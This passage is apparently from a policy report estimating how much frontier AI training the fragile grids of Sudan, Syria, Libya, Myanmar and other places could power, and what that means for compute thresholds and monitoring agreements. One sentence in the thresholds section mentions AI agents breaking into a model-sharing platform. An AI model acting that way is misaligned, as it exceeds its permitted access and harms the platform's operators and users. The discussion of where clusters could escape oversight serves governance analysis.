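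Some of that loss had causes other than bombing. In July 2026 the energy ministry blamed power cuts on shortages of fuel and spare parts, plants down for maintenance, and the suspension of imports from Ethiopia (The North Africa Post's *Sudan*). Sudan's main refinery, north of Khartoum, stopped in 2023 and burned in January 2025, so oil-fired plants depend on imported fuel. Demand was also rising again as people returned home. Some areas had blackouts of more than 18 hours a day.

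The two officials cited a union survey that found nearly half of the country's best electricity engineers and technicians had gone abroad since 2023. By July, the remaining engineers had still restored more than 260 MW of capacity, over 20 substations and 1,700 kilometers of line, and they expected the restored capacity to pass 600 MW.

Attacks had already damaged some substations in Sudan by July, and many more followed in the autumn. The rights group Emergency Lawyers counted fifteen substations attacked between early October and November 1 (AP, 2026). Sudan's government and the rights group blamed the RSF, which did not immediately respond. Substations are easy targets because they stand in the open and their transformers are full of oil. They are also hard to replace, since a large transformer can take two years to arrive. In Al-Dabbah, residents found their substation completely burned.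 Al-Monitor's *RSF drones knock out five Sudanese power stations, causing blackouts* (2026) put the population of the four states affected by one group of strikes at about 14.1 million.

Losing one substation can cut power to a whole district. On October 26 a drone hit the Mashkour substation in White Nile state. The town of El Dueim had no electricity for four days, then returned to a rota in which each half of the town loses power from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. every second day (Taj Elsir (2026), in *Sudan*). The rota nominally provides an average of 20 hours of power a day, more than Yangon gets. Rabak, which gets its power through the same substation, still had none after 14 days, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). A developer would have lost four days of training in El Dueim and at least two weeks in Rabak, where there was no date for a restart.

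Drones also hit Um Dabakir, Sudan's largest thermal plant, with a capacity of 500 MW, on October 28. The attack destroyed four transformers, damaged three generating units and shut down the whole station. White Nile and North Kordofan states lost their connection to the grid, and the regional network director expected the effects to last for months.

That left the Merowe Dam on the Nile, with a capacity of 1,250 MW, as the last major source. An employee of the state electricity company told AP that it supplies more than 70 percent of the country's electricity and that the other dams together produce no more than 100 MW. In August, a fire cut off Merowe's supply completely. The energy minister said then that Sudan was waiting for parts from abroad and had no timetable for restoring power (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Merowe Dam Outage Brings Sudan’s Power Crisis Back Into Focus* (2026)).

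The cluster would take only about 5 percent of 1,100 MW, but the unreliable supply rules it out. With power for 6 to 8 hours a day, a 90-day run would take 270 to 360 days before counting restarts, and the grid would have to keep working throughout. A site next to Merowe would have the best supply in the country, but it would depend on one dam, one switchyard and whatever air defenses the army keeps there.

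Diesel generators do little to make up for lost grid power. A baker in Al-Dabbah told AP that he had a generator but could not find diesel anywhere in the city, and farmers there could not run their pumps.

### Unpaid bills in Yemen

Yemen is a clearer example than Sudan of how a grid can fail for lack of money. In 2015, fighting shut down the country's main gas-fired plant, at Marib, which had supplied the capital, Sanaa, over a long transmission line. Households in Sanaa bought solar panels or paid private generator owners for power, and many never returned to the public grid.

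Aden, the seat of the internationally recognized government, kept its public utility, which burns mostly diesel and heavy fuel oil. The utility sells power far below cost, and many customers don't pay their bills. The government covered the losses with income from oil exports until October 2022, when Houthi forces, who hold Sanaa, began attacking the export terminals with drones. The exports stopped, and the government could no longer buy enough fuel. In the summer of 2025 the city needed 600 to 700 MW and at times had less than 200 MW, some of it from a solar plant that delivers nothing at night.

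People who get four hours of electricity a day see little reason to pay for it, so the utility has less money for fuel and supplies fewer hours, which makes people even less willing to pay. A developer who paid in dollars and in advance would be an unusually good customer for the utility. But the fuel for 59 MW would still have to come by ship, and crowds in Aden have protested in the streets over blackouts every summer for years.

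### How fast Syria recovered

When the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria was generating 915 MW and most people had electricity for one or two hours a day. In September 2026 the energy minister, Mohammad al-Bashir, told parliament that output had reached 3,500 MW and that most provinces had electricity for 18 to 20 hours a day (Alzuhairi 2026, *Energy minister says Syria boosts power generation to 3,500 MW*). That is an average increase of about 120 MW a month, or the demand of two example clusters.

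A minister released the figures through the state news agency, and a new government has a strong incentive to advertise a recovery. The hours of supply are more convincing because anyone in Damascus or Aleppo could check them at home.

Most of the increase probably came from fuel rather than construction. *Syria needs 8,000 MW to stabilize electricity supply* (Deeb, 2026) lists the units that engineers have brought back into service: 150 MW at Baniyas, 100 MW at Mhardeh, two small units of 25 MW at al-Taym for emergencies, and one turbine at a dam on the Euphrates. Together they account for perhaps 400 MW of an increase of nearly 2,600 MW. The list may be incomplete, but the other plants were largely idle for lack of gas. Qatar began paying for gas delivered through Jordan in March 2025, and gas from Azerbaijan began arriving through Türkiye that August. Western governments lifted most of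 their sanctions over the same year, which made it easier to pay for fuel and parts.

This kind of recovery is fast but can also reverse quickly. On September 30, ten days after the minister's speech, an explosion at the Tishreen thermal plant near Damascus damaged the plant's equipment and gas pipeline. The plant has a nominal capacity of 1,050 MW and was still out of service in mid-November. Fuel-oil plants were down to 300 to 450 MW out of about 1,200 MW because fuel had become scarce and expensive. Attacks on the network added to the shortage, and the utility increased its rationing.

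An energy expert whom Deeb quotes in November put generation at about 3,500 MW. That is the minister's figure from September, before Tishreen stopped, so it is likely out of date. Output in November was probably between 2,500 and 3,500 MW, depending on how much Tishreen had been producing.

Even at 3,500 MW, Syria met only about half of the 6,500 to 7,000 MW that experts think it needs, yet most provinces had power for 18 to 20 hours a day. The demand estimates probably describe the highest hours of the year, while September is fairly mild. Earlier rationing also led people to use solar panels and batteries, and they still do. A street can also have electricity for 20 hours a day without enough to run all its air conditioners.

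Losses are a bigger obstacle in Syria than in Myanmar. More than 35 percent of the electricity Syria generates never reaches paying customers, which is over 1,200 MW at the September output. Cutting losses to 20 percent, the first target that the economist Asaad al-Ashi proposes, would recover about 525 MW, nearly nine times what the cluster needs. But much of the loss is theft, and people who lose an illegal connection still want electricity, although they might use less if they had to pay for it.

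The finances are also weak. The electricity company owes the gas company $1.65 billion, and in some provinces it collects so little from customers that it has trouble buying more gas. Every group of customers pays less than cost. Households pay about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 150 kilowatt-hours a month. If that price includes the 75 percent subsidy that al-Bashir gave for the first tier, the full cost is about 18 cents. Industrial and high-voltage users get a 26 percent subsidy, which would put their price at roughly 13 cents. At that price, the example run's 96 GWh would cost about $13 million, compared with $6 million in Laos and $42 million in Myanmar.

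Syria also sells power on lines exempt from rationing, which is what a developer would most want, and customers on those lines get a 30 percent subsidy. A 59 MW cluster on such a line would take 1.7 percent of the September output. Its owners would have to persuade the government to allow this while it is trying to keep Damascus supplied with electricity.

On December 6, 2026, the energy ministers of Syria and Türkiye opened a 500 MW connection between their grids (Ahmad, 2026, *Syria, Türkiye inaugurate 500-megawatt electricity interconnection project*). It could add about 14 percent to the September output if Türkiye has power to sell and Syria can pay for it. A Czech company will repair 639 MW at Aleppo, and the Qatari company UCC is working on two plants of 1,000 MW each. Pledges to Syria total more than $10 billion, according to *Syria can rebuild its power sector with lessons learned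 from Jordan* (Zawati and Rabadi, 2026).

One expert expects supply to improve within one to two years and to become more stable in three to five. But al-Bashir expects demand to double by 2030, to 13,000 or 14,000 MW. The planned gas and solar plants total 4,800 MW. Even if all of them are built, their output and the September output together would leave the country about 5,000 MW short of that demand, so a data center would compete with other customers for years.

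### Libya's large grid and its miners

Libya has the biggest grid of the eight countries and its own oil and gas, yet it had blackouts of up to 10 hours a day in and around Tripoli in July 2026 (The National, *Libyans block roads as protests over power crisis hit capital*, 2026). Temperatures had reached 50°C. The utility, the General Electricity Company of Libya (GECOL), lost about 1,350 MW of generating capacity between mid-July and July 25, after several plants and lines failed. It blamed gas and fuel shortages, along with technical and "security-related" problems (Xinhua, *Prolonged power outages spark protests in Libya*, 2026).

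Two governments claim to run Libya. Abdul Hamid Dbeibah heads the UN-recognized one in Tripoli, and the commander Khalifa Hifter dominates the east. GECOL, the state electricity company, has to ration power across both areas, even though armed groups can refuse to have their supply cut. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Libyans Denounce ‘Double Standards’ in Rolling Blackouts* (2026) found that many people were angrier about how unequally the cuts were shared between cities than about the blackouts themselves.

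Protests over the outages made Libya's power shortage worse. Around July 27, protesters entered the Mellitah gas complex west of Tripoli and closed the lines that feed the power plants, which stopped several generators. The defense ministry retook the site, gas flowed again and the grid recovered within about a day (AP's *Protesters storm key energy complex in Libya during demonstrations over power outages* (2026)). In Haiti in May 2025, residents of Mirebalais shut down the Péligre hydropower plant because the government had failed to protect them from gangs. In both countries, a crowd without heavy weapons could turn off a large share of the national supply. A data center that kept running during blackouts would be an obvious site for further protests.

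GECOL may since have replaced most of the lost capacity with a new plant, which will also need fuel. In late July the company was finishing the 1,320 MW plant in South Tripoli and expected to connect it soon, according to the Libyan news site Alwasat.

Cheap electricity and weak control have made Libya a center for bitcoin mining. The price is as low as 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and many Libyans don't pay their bills. At that price, electricity for the example run would cost about $384,000. The law is unclear, since Libya banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2018 and imports of mining machines in 2022 but never explicitly banned mining. Estimates of how much power the miners use differ by a factor of 20.

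The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025) gives the lowest estimate of the electricity used by bitcoin mining in Libya, 0.855 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2 percent of national output. That is an average of 98 MW and implies a total output of about 4,900 MW, which is believable for Libya. The same article quotes Dbeibah as saying that mining wastes 1,000 to 1,500 MW "per operation", and a GECOL director as saying that it wastes more than 2,000 MW "per transaction".

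Those last two figures cannot be right as printed. A transaction doesn't have a load in megawatts, and a single mine of 1,000 MW would draw about as much as the computers at the New Carlisle data center. Libyan Express's *Libya’s crypto boom goes underground* nevertheless repeats 1,000 to 1,500 MW as the load of single sites. Dbeibah more likely meant the load of all mines in the country.

Dbeibah's figure of 1,000 to 1,500 MW looks far too high, even as a national total for mining. Libya had about 0.6 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in 2021. Yousef's *Blame It on the Bitcoin* puts the electricity used by all bitcoin mining at 97 terawatt-hours a year, so Libya's share would be about 0.58 terawatt-hours, or an average of 66 MW. Dbeibah's figure would be 9 to 14 percent of the world total. He also had a motive to exaggerate, because hidden miners are a more convenient explanation for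 blackouts than his government's record. Yousef points out that Libya's shortages began before its mining, and that the grid could supply only two thirds of the summer peak.

The low estimates have a weakness of their own. The 0.6 percent rests on the internet addresses of miners, and people who mine illegally have good reason to disguise theirs. It is also five years old. Police raids give a partial check:

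- In Benghazi in April 2024, the authorities seized more than 1,000 machines that reportedly earned $45,000 a month. At that time $45 a month was about what an old machine drawing 1.4 kW could earn, so the whole site probably used about 1.5 MW.
- In 2023 security forces arrested 50 Chinese nationals and seized an estimated 100,000 machines. If that count is right and all of them were running, they drew 140 MW with old machines or 350 MW with recent ones, which is more than the 2021 estimate for the entire country.

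The count of 100,000 may be inflated, as police counts often are. A fair guess is that Libyan mining has drawn between 100 MW and a few hundred MW, spread over many sites, and nobody has published evidence that it drew 1,000 MW.

How miners get their power matters more here than how much they use. According to Libyan Express, militias give them guarded sites and electricity in return for a share of the profits, and local authorities cannot or will not step in. In November 2025 a court sentenced nine people who had run their machines inside a steel factory in Zliten, where a large electrical load would not stand out. Yousef mentions mining in buildings that house government offices. A developer with the right protector could probably draw tens of megawatts in Libya without GECOL's agreement. The same weak enforcement lets everyone else take power, and GECOL blames its network's instability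 on illegal connections and the theft of lines and pylons.

### Why Ukraine still delivers more

Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid with far more missiles and drones than the RSF has used in Sudan. In January 2026, during one of the worst periods, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country could supply about 11 GW of the 18 GW it needed. That is 61 percent of demand, a share not much higher than Syria's. But 11 GW is ten times what Sudan produced before its latest losses, and the example cluster would use only half a percent of it.

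Ukraine had over 50 GW of installed capacity before the full invasion of 2022. That capacity was built for a Soviet industrial economy that had since shrunk, so the country could lose many plants before it ran short of power. Three nuclear plants in government-held territory supply more than half of its electricity, and Russia has mostly struck the substations around them rather than the reactors.

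How quickly the power comes back depends on spare parts, engineers and connections to neighboring grids rather than on size. Ukrainian crews have often restored a city's supply within hours or days of an attack. The grid operator built concrete shelters around its transformers and stockpiled spare equipment, much of it from foreign donors. In March 2022, three weeks into the invasion, it connected the grid to continental Europe's, and by late 2024 it could import about 2 GW. In the late summer of 2025, Ukraine exported more electricity than it imported. Rabak waited two weeks for one substation because Sudan had few spare parts, few engineers and no line to a neighbor with a strong grid.

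Libya, by comparison, has a large grid and its own fuel reserves, yet it lost 1,350 MW in about ten days without a bombing campaign. A large grid has more capacity left after damage, so even a badly run one can power a cluster that would overwhelm a small grid. Whether that capacity stays available for 90 days in a row depends much less on the grid's size than on repair crews, paid fuel bills and an operator whose orders people follow. Ukraine has all of these, but its government also controls who connects to the grid, so a developer looking for a place without rules would gain nothing there.

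### Where 10 MW would be noticeable

A 10 MW load is a sixth of the example cluster's demand. On the larger grids it would be too small to distinguish from the daily errors in demand forecasts, but other customers on the smallest grids would notice it immediately.

| Grid | Output used for comparison (MW) | Share taken by 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | 4,900 | 0.2% |
| Syria | 3,500 | 0.3% |
| Sudan | 1,100 | 0.9% |
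| Afghanistan, with imports | 900 | About 1% |
| Aden, Yemen | 200 | 5% |
| Haiti | 50 to 100 | 10 to 20% |
| Mogadishu, Somalia | 30 to 60 | 17 to 33% |
| Juba, South Sudan | 30 | 33% |

The grids in Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan are too small to supply 10 MW without noticeably reducing the supply to other users, and Aden's is a borderline case. In Juba the load would also be unsafe, because it is more than twice what a grid of that size could withstand losing at once. The power companies in Mogadishu and Juba could add diesel engines for a customer who paid enough, but those engines would in effect be a private power plant connected to the grid.

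Sudan's 0.9 percent figure is misleading for towns that drone attacks have cut off from the national grid. A town running on a few generators of its own has a grid as small as Juba's.

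## What scale of training could these grids support?

A tenth of the average output of Myanmar's grid, supplied continuously for 90 days, could support a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is four times the size of a recent frontier run, but less than a tenth of what all of Colossus 2 could do in the same time. With the same share for the same period, the grids of Libya, Syria, Laos, Sudan and Afghanistan could each support a run of more than 10^26 FLOP, but the smallest grids and those of the breakaway regions could not.

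### From megawatts to FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips needs 59 MW for 90 days, so each megawatt from the grid supports about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP over that period, or about 2.8 × 10^24 on GB200s. The table gives the reference points in units of 10^25 FLOP. The figure for Colossus 2 assumes that all its chips worked on a single 90-day run at 40 percent utilization.

| Yardstick | Size (10^25 FLOP) | Power on H100s (MW) | Power on GB200s (MW) |
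|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| A 10^26 run, also California's threshold | 10 | 59 | 36 |
| Colossus 2, whole site for 90 days | 450 | – | 1,740 |

This section considers three cases for each place, in which a developer uses only power that nobody uses now, takes 10 percent of average output away from other customers, or takes everything that one large plant delivers. The 10 percent is illustrative, since nobody has shown how much power a government could divert before blackouts became a threat to it. Bitcoin miners took roughly 2 percent of national output in Libya, by the lowest estimate, and at one point over a third of demand in Laos, so 10 percent is within the range that miners have taken from grids.

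The FLOP columns use the same unit as the yardsticks, so 1 is the EU threshold and 10 is a 10^26 run.

| Place | Unused now (MW) | 10% share (MW) | Share on H100s | Share on GB200s | Large plant (MW) | Plant on H100s | Plant on GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 0 | 490 | 83 | 140 | South Tripoli, 1,320 rated | 220 | 370 |
| Syria | 0 | 350 | 59 | 97 | Tishreen, 0 in November (1,050 rated) | 0 | 0 |
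| Myanmar | 0 by day, unknown at night | 250 | 42 | 69 | Yeywa, 320 to 470 | 54 to 80 | 89 to 130 |
| Laos, domestic grid | 0 to 350, wet months only | 190 | 32 | 53 | Nam Ngum 3, 480 rated (from 2027) | 81 | 130 |
| Sudan | 0 | 110 | 19 | 31 | Merowe, perhaps 770 | 130 | 210 |
| Afghanistan | 0 | 90 | 15 | 25 | – | – | – |
| Northern Cyprus | 0 in summer | Up to 30 | 5 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Abkhazia | 0 in winter | 23 to 34 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 9 | Enguri, 400 on average | 68 | 110 |
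| Aden | 0 | 20 | 3 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Transnistria | 0 without more gas | 18 | 3 | 5 | Cuciurgan, 150 (January 2025) | 25 | 42 |
| Haiti | 0 | 5 to 10 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.8 | – | – | – |
| Hargeisa, Mogadishu or Juba | About 0 | 3 to 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.7 | – | – | – |

Some of these figures are generous. Syria's share uses output from September 2026, before Tishreen failed. Merowe's 770 MW is 70 percent of what Sudan produced before the autumn drone strikes, and a fire cut the dam off completely in August. The largest plants in Laos sell most of their power abroad, so the table uses a dam that the state utility owns.

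Nearly all the values in the "unused" column are zero. The World Bank (2023) found that Myanmar's grid was already short by up to about 300 MW in 2019, before the coup. Laos may have a surplus in the wet months, because miners have cut their load by about 350 MW since the peak of the boom. If no other customer has taken that power, it could support almost 6 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, provided the run started on time and the rains didn't end early. Enguri also generates more electricity than Abkhazia needs in early summer, but Georgia uses the excess.

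Only a conditional estimate is possible for Myanmar at night. Every 100 MW of capacity that stood idle for six hours a night would support about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training over 90 days, four times the EU threshold. This allows for a save and a half-hour restart each day, and assumes the dams have water to spare.

The plant column is the least realistic. If a single load larger than about 8 to 16 percent of running generation disconnects, it can endanger an isolated grid. The 10 percent share falls within that range, but Yeywa's whole output could be up to 19 percent of Myanmar's average output, and Cuciurgan's is nearly all of Transnistria's electricity.

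### Myanmar worked through

The 2,500 MW average is based on the daily output that Eleven Media reported in early 2026 and is probably a little high for a full year. The ministry's loss figures imply about 2,200 MW. Aenert's *Myanmar • Electricity and Renewable energy*, which uses American government data, gives 20.38 TWh for 2022, an average of about 2,330 MW. At 2,200 MW, all the results below would be 12 percent lower.

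A tenth of 2,500 MW is 250 MW, enough for about 138,000 H100s. Running continuously for 90 days, they would perform 250 × 1.7 × 10^24, or about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The plants would need to generate about 270 MW to deliver 250 MW, because about 8 percent of the country's generation is lost in the plants and on the long-distance lines, according to Eleven Media.

Limited hours of supply reduce the total further. A customer on Yangon's timetable gets power for 16 hours a day, with two four-hour cuts, which leaves two thirds of the computation, or 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Because the cuts are scheduled, the developer can save the model's progress just before each one. Saving takes two minutes and restarting takes half an hour, so two cuts a day use up another 7 percent of the powered time, leaving 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cuts came without warning, the developer would have to repeat any work done since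 the last save, which would reduce the total to about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The half-hour restart is optimistic for a cluster this big, because the grid operator would have to accept a load that rises by more than 8 MW a minute. A cautious operator might insist on 2 MW a minute. The cluster would then need about two hours to return to full power, and the loss from announced cuts would roughly double, to about 13 percent.

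In the Ayeyarwady Region, where the power timetable is two hours on and six off, the same cluster would manage 6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With the slow restart, it would never reach full power before the next cut. No developer would choose this region, but the example shows how little computation a large cluster can do on a grid with such frequent cuts.

A developer with official backing would more likely get power all day, as favored factories in Mon State reportedly do. The figure that assumes no power cuts, about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, is therefore the best single estimate for a project the government wants, and the Yangon figure is the best for one it only tolerates. The government-backed project would receive as much electricity as 1.4 million homes do now, or about a fifth of the grid's customers. Splitting the load between two sites would be wise, because the cautious limit for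 one load on this grid is about 200 MW.

### Which assumption matters most

The number of hours of power per day affects the result more than the type of chip or the length of the run. The table starts with the 250 MW share powering H100s 24 hours a day for 90 days, then changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Total FLOP | Compared with the starting case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 × 10^26 | 1 |
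| Chips as at Huawei's Horinger campus | 2.8 × 10^26 | 0.7 |
| GB200 chips | 6.9 × 10^26 | 1.6 |
| 45 days | 2.1 × 10^26 | 0.5 |
| 180 days | 8.5 × 10^26 | 2 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^27 | 4 |
| 16 hours a day, announced cuts | 2.6 × 10^26 | 0.6 |
| 6 hours a day, announced cuts | 7.8 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| 6 hours a day, sudden cuts | 6.0 × 10^25 | 0.14 |

The best electricity supply in Myanmar is seven times the worst. Extending a run from 90 days to a year allows four times as much training, and Huawei's and Nvidia's hardware differ by a factor of about 2.5. A developer can make up for hours of poor supply by running for longer, but each extra month adds to the risk that a power line fails or the government changes its mind.

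If half the computation went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the cluster would complete only about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Even with all the worst entries combined, meaning Huawei-class chips and six hours of power a day that stops without warning, the total is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Myanmar could therefore pass the EU threshold under any of these assumptions. The 10 percent share affects the result more than any one of them, and it is a guess about politics. Lowering the share to 1 percent would by itself reduce the starting case to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

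### A run, a site and a developer

The same 250 MW would power four 10^26 FLOP training runs at once on H100s, or nearly seven on GB200s. But Colossus 2's facility power is about seven times as much, or roughly 70 percent of Myanmar's average output. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would need 2.7 GW, according to Epoch AI's figures, which is more than Myanmar generates on average.

Transnistria's working generators at Cuciurgan could deliver 1,720 MW, almost exactly what Colossus 2 needs, if the region had the gas to run them. The Enguri hydroelectric plant produces about 1,300 MW at full flow, which could run New Carlisle for a few weeks a year during the snowmelt if Georgia gave up its share of the power.

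A grid can support less final training if it must also power the rest of an AI company's computing. If a developer had Myanmar's 250 MW share all year and divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, with less than a tenth going to final training runs, it could do about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of final training. MiniMax had less computing overall but used a larger share of it for final runs, and the same division here would allow about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. On this measure, Myanmar's share supports a company that trains one or two frontier-sized models a year and runs the experiments behind them, while Laos's 190 MW supports a slightly smaller company. Transnistria's 18 MW is about what MiniMax or Z.ai used for research.

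A training project could fail for lack of chips, skilled staff or network links even where the grid could power it.

### The legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate more closely. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's wording, quoted by the California Department of Technology, also counts any reinforcement learning done after the original run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

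Crossing either threshold imposes duties on the developer but doesn't prohibit the training. The laws apply only to developers with some connection to the EU or California, such as customers there. For a cluster in Yangon or Benghazi, the thresholds are best read as a rough guide to which models lawmakers worry about.

A compute threshold is attractive in practice because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended the threshold as a first filter for picking out models that need closer evaluation, and recommended that regulators keep updating it and combine it with other measures. The California department has to review its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify them.

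FLOP now track ability less well than they did. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model after extra training in reasoning. Scores on a hard science test rose from 48 to 77 percent, although the extra training likely took less than a tenth as much compute as the original. Distillation causes a similar problem. Under the rules, typically only the small run that produces the student model counts, not the much larger one that produced its teacher.

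In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that American rules should apply from 10^25 FLOP. It added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall further, and that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make more sense. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said in December that rules relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had not covered the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. He expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

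On H100s, the change lowers the power needed to cross the threshold from 59 MW, which requires a high-voltage connection, to about 6 MW, which a single 22 kV line could carry. At the 10 percent share, Transnistria, Abkhazia, Northern Cyprus and Aden could also cross it, while Haiti and Mogadishu are borderline.

But the proposal also has a size test, covering only developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Renting the 138,000 chips of the Myanmar example for 90 days would cost about $450 million to $890 million at the prices used earlier. A newcomer that did this once, with few experiments and no sales, could train a model 40 times over the line without being a "covered developer". The size test makes sense for sparing universities and start-ups, but it would be a gap in a law meant to deal with havens.

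The number of models above the thresholds depends on how much compute future training runs use. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to suspect that Epoch AI's forecast is too high.

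### Does this weaken agreements that watch large sites?

Anthropic's disclosure started an argument within a day. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would let everyone publish improvements in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption is wrong if a modest cluster can already train a frontier model. Another commenter concluded more narrowly that secret projects are easier than expected under Plan A and that a pause could not last as long.

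Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guesses that training Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, reproducing Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

That reply is only partly reassuring for the grids compared here, because six of the places in the table could power a 10^26 run with a tenth of their output. Nesov's numbers rule out Aden and Transnistria, at least on a 90-day schedule. They don't rule out Myanmar or Libya, even if the true figure is 3 × 10^26, which would need 109 MW on GB200s. The reply works better against a secret cluster in a rich country, where the owner might have to keep the whole site small enough to go unnoticed.

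Kaplan went further than either commenter. 机器之心 reported that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, as AI speeds up the research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, a developer's total compute matters more than the size of its largest run, and a company with 250 MW is far behind one with gigawatts, even though both can train a model of the same size.

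*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload in chip-hours and disclose how much goes to improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. This could work for companies that agree to audits, but not for a cluster whose owner refuses. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves many chips with other owners.

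Limits on compute may not stop the methods from improving either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed even under a cap of eight H100s, which draw roughly 15 kilowatts, an amount any grid in the table could spare. But the compute needed to develop the more demanding improvements has doubled every year, so a researcher with only eight H100s would be unable to do a growing share of the work.

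An agreement can respond by setting lower limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so the news that frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP does little to weaken it. However, inspectors would have to find sites of about 0.6 MW, comparable to an ordinary office building's supply. Plans to monitor only the largest campuses look weaker than they did before December 2026. Plans that also include tracking chips or asking grid operators about new loads of a few megawatts are less affected, though asking works only where there is an operator willing to answer.

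A large training cluster would be easier to notice on a small grid. In Hargeisa or Juba, a 36 MW cluster would need about as much power as the whole city has, so its presence would be obvious. In Libya, it would use less than 1 percent of the country's electricity output and would be harder to notice, since estimates of how much electricity bitcoin miners use there already differ by a factor of 20.

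California has responded to uncertain thresholds by asking for more powers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and authority to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The state could enforce such an order only if a company or building were within reach of its courts.

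### Two years ahead

Within two years, the same grid would be more than adequate for what counts as frontier training today, but it could be inadequate for frontier training by then.

Leading chips get about 40 percent more efficient each year, so in two years a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 18 MW instead of the 36 MW it needs on GB200s. If algorithms also improved sixfold each year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, training a model as capable as the one that run could produce today would take a 36th of the computation and about 0.5 MW. The second year's gain is less certain. The model would need about 1.2 MW if algorithms improved fourfold a year, and 18 MW if they didn't improve.

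The power a typical frontier run will need in late 2028 depends on how fast its compute grows. If compute grew fourfold a year, the run would reach 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and need about 290 MW, even on the better chips. If Kaplan is right that developers can stay under 10^26 FLOP, it would need the same 18 MW. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling annually and OpenAI's tripling, but those totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how fast the compute in a single training run is growing.

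The table shows how many 90-day training runs each 10 percent share could power at once, assuming that electricity output stays at today's level and that the developer can get current chips both times.

| Grid | A 10^26 run, 2026 | A frontier run, 2028, if compute grows fourfold a year | A frontier run, 2028, if it stays at 10^26 | A model equal to 2026's frontier, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 14 | 1.7 | 27 | 960 |
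| Syria | 10 | 1.2 | 19 | 690 |
| Myanmar | 7 | 0.9 | 14 | 490 |
| Laos | 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 370 |
| Sudan | 3 | 0.4 | 6 | 220 |
| Afghanistan | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 180 |
| Aden | 0.6 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 39 |
| Transnistria | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Juba | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 6 |

In the fast-growth column, only Libya and Syria could still power a frontier run, and the column's starting point may be too low. If Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP better represents today's frontier, the 2028 run would need about 880 MW, more than any share in the table.

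Changes to the grids are unlikely to affect the scale of training they could support as much within two years. Myanmar's existing plants could generate at most about 4,000 MW, according to Myanmar Digital News. That is less than a fifth above the 3,400 MW peak of January 2026, and demand is growing by 15 percent a year. Syria could gain more if its pipelines and plants stay intact.

The last column has the largest figures and is the least certain. Dividing its figures by 36 removes the assumed gains from future improvements in algorithms. Even without those gains, Transnistria could just about match the 2026 frontier. With them, Juba could too, though its 30 MW grid could safely lose no more than about 2 to 5 MW at once, and the developer would have to pay for the diesel.
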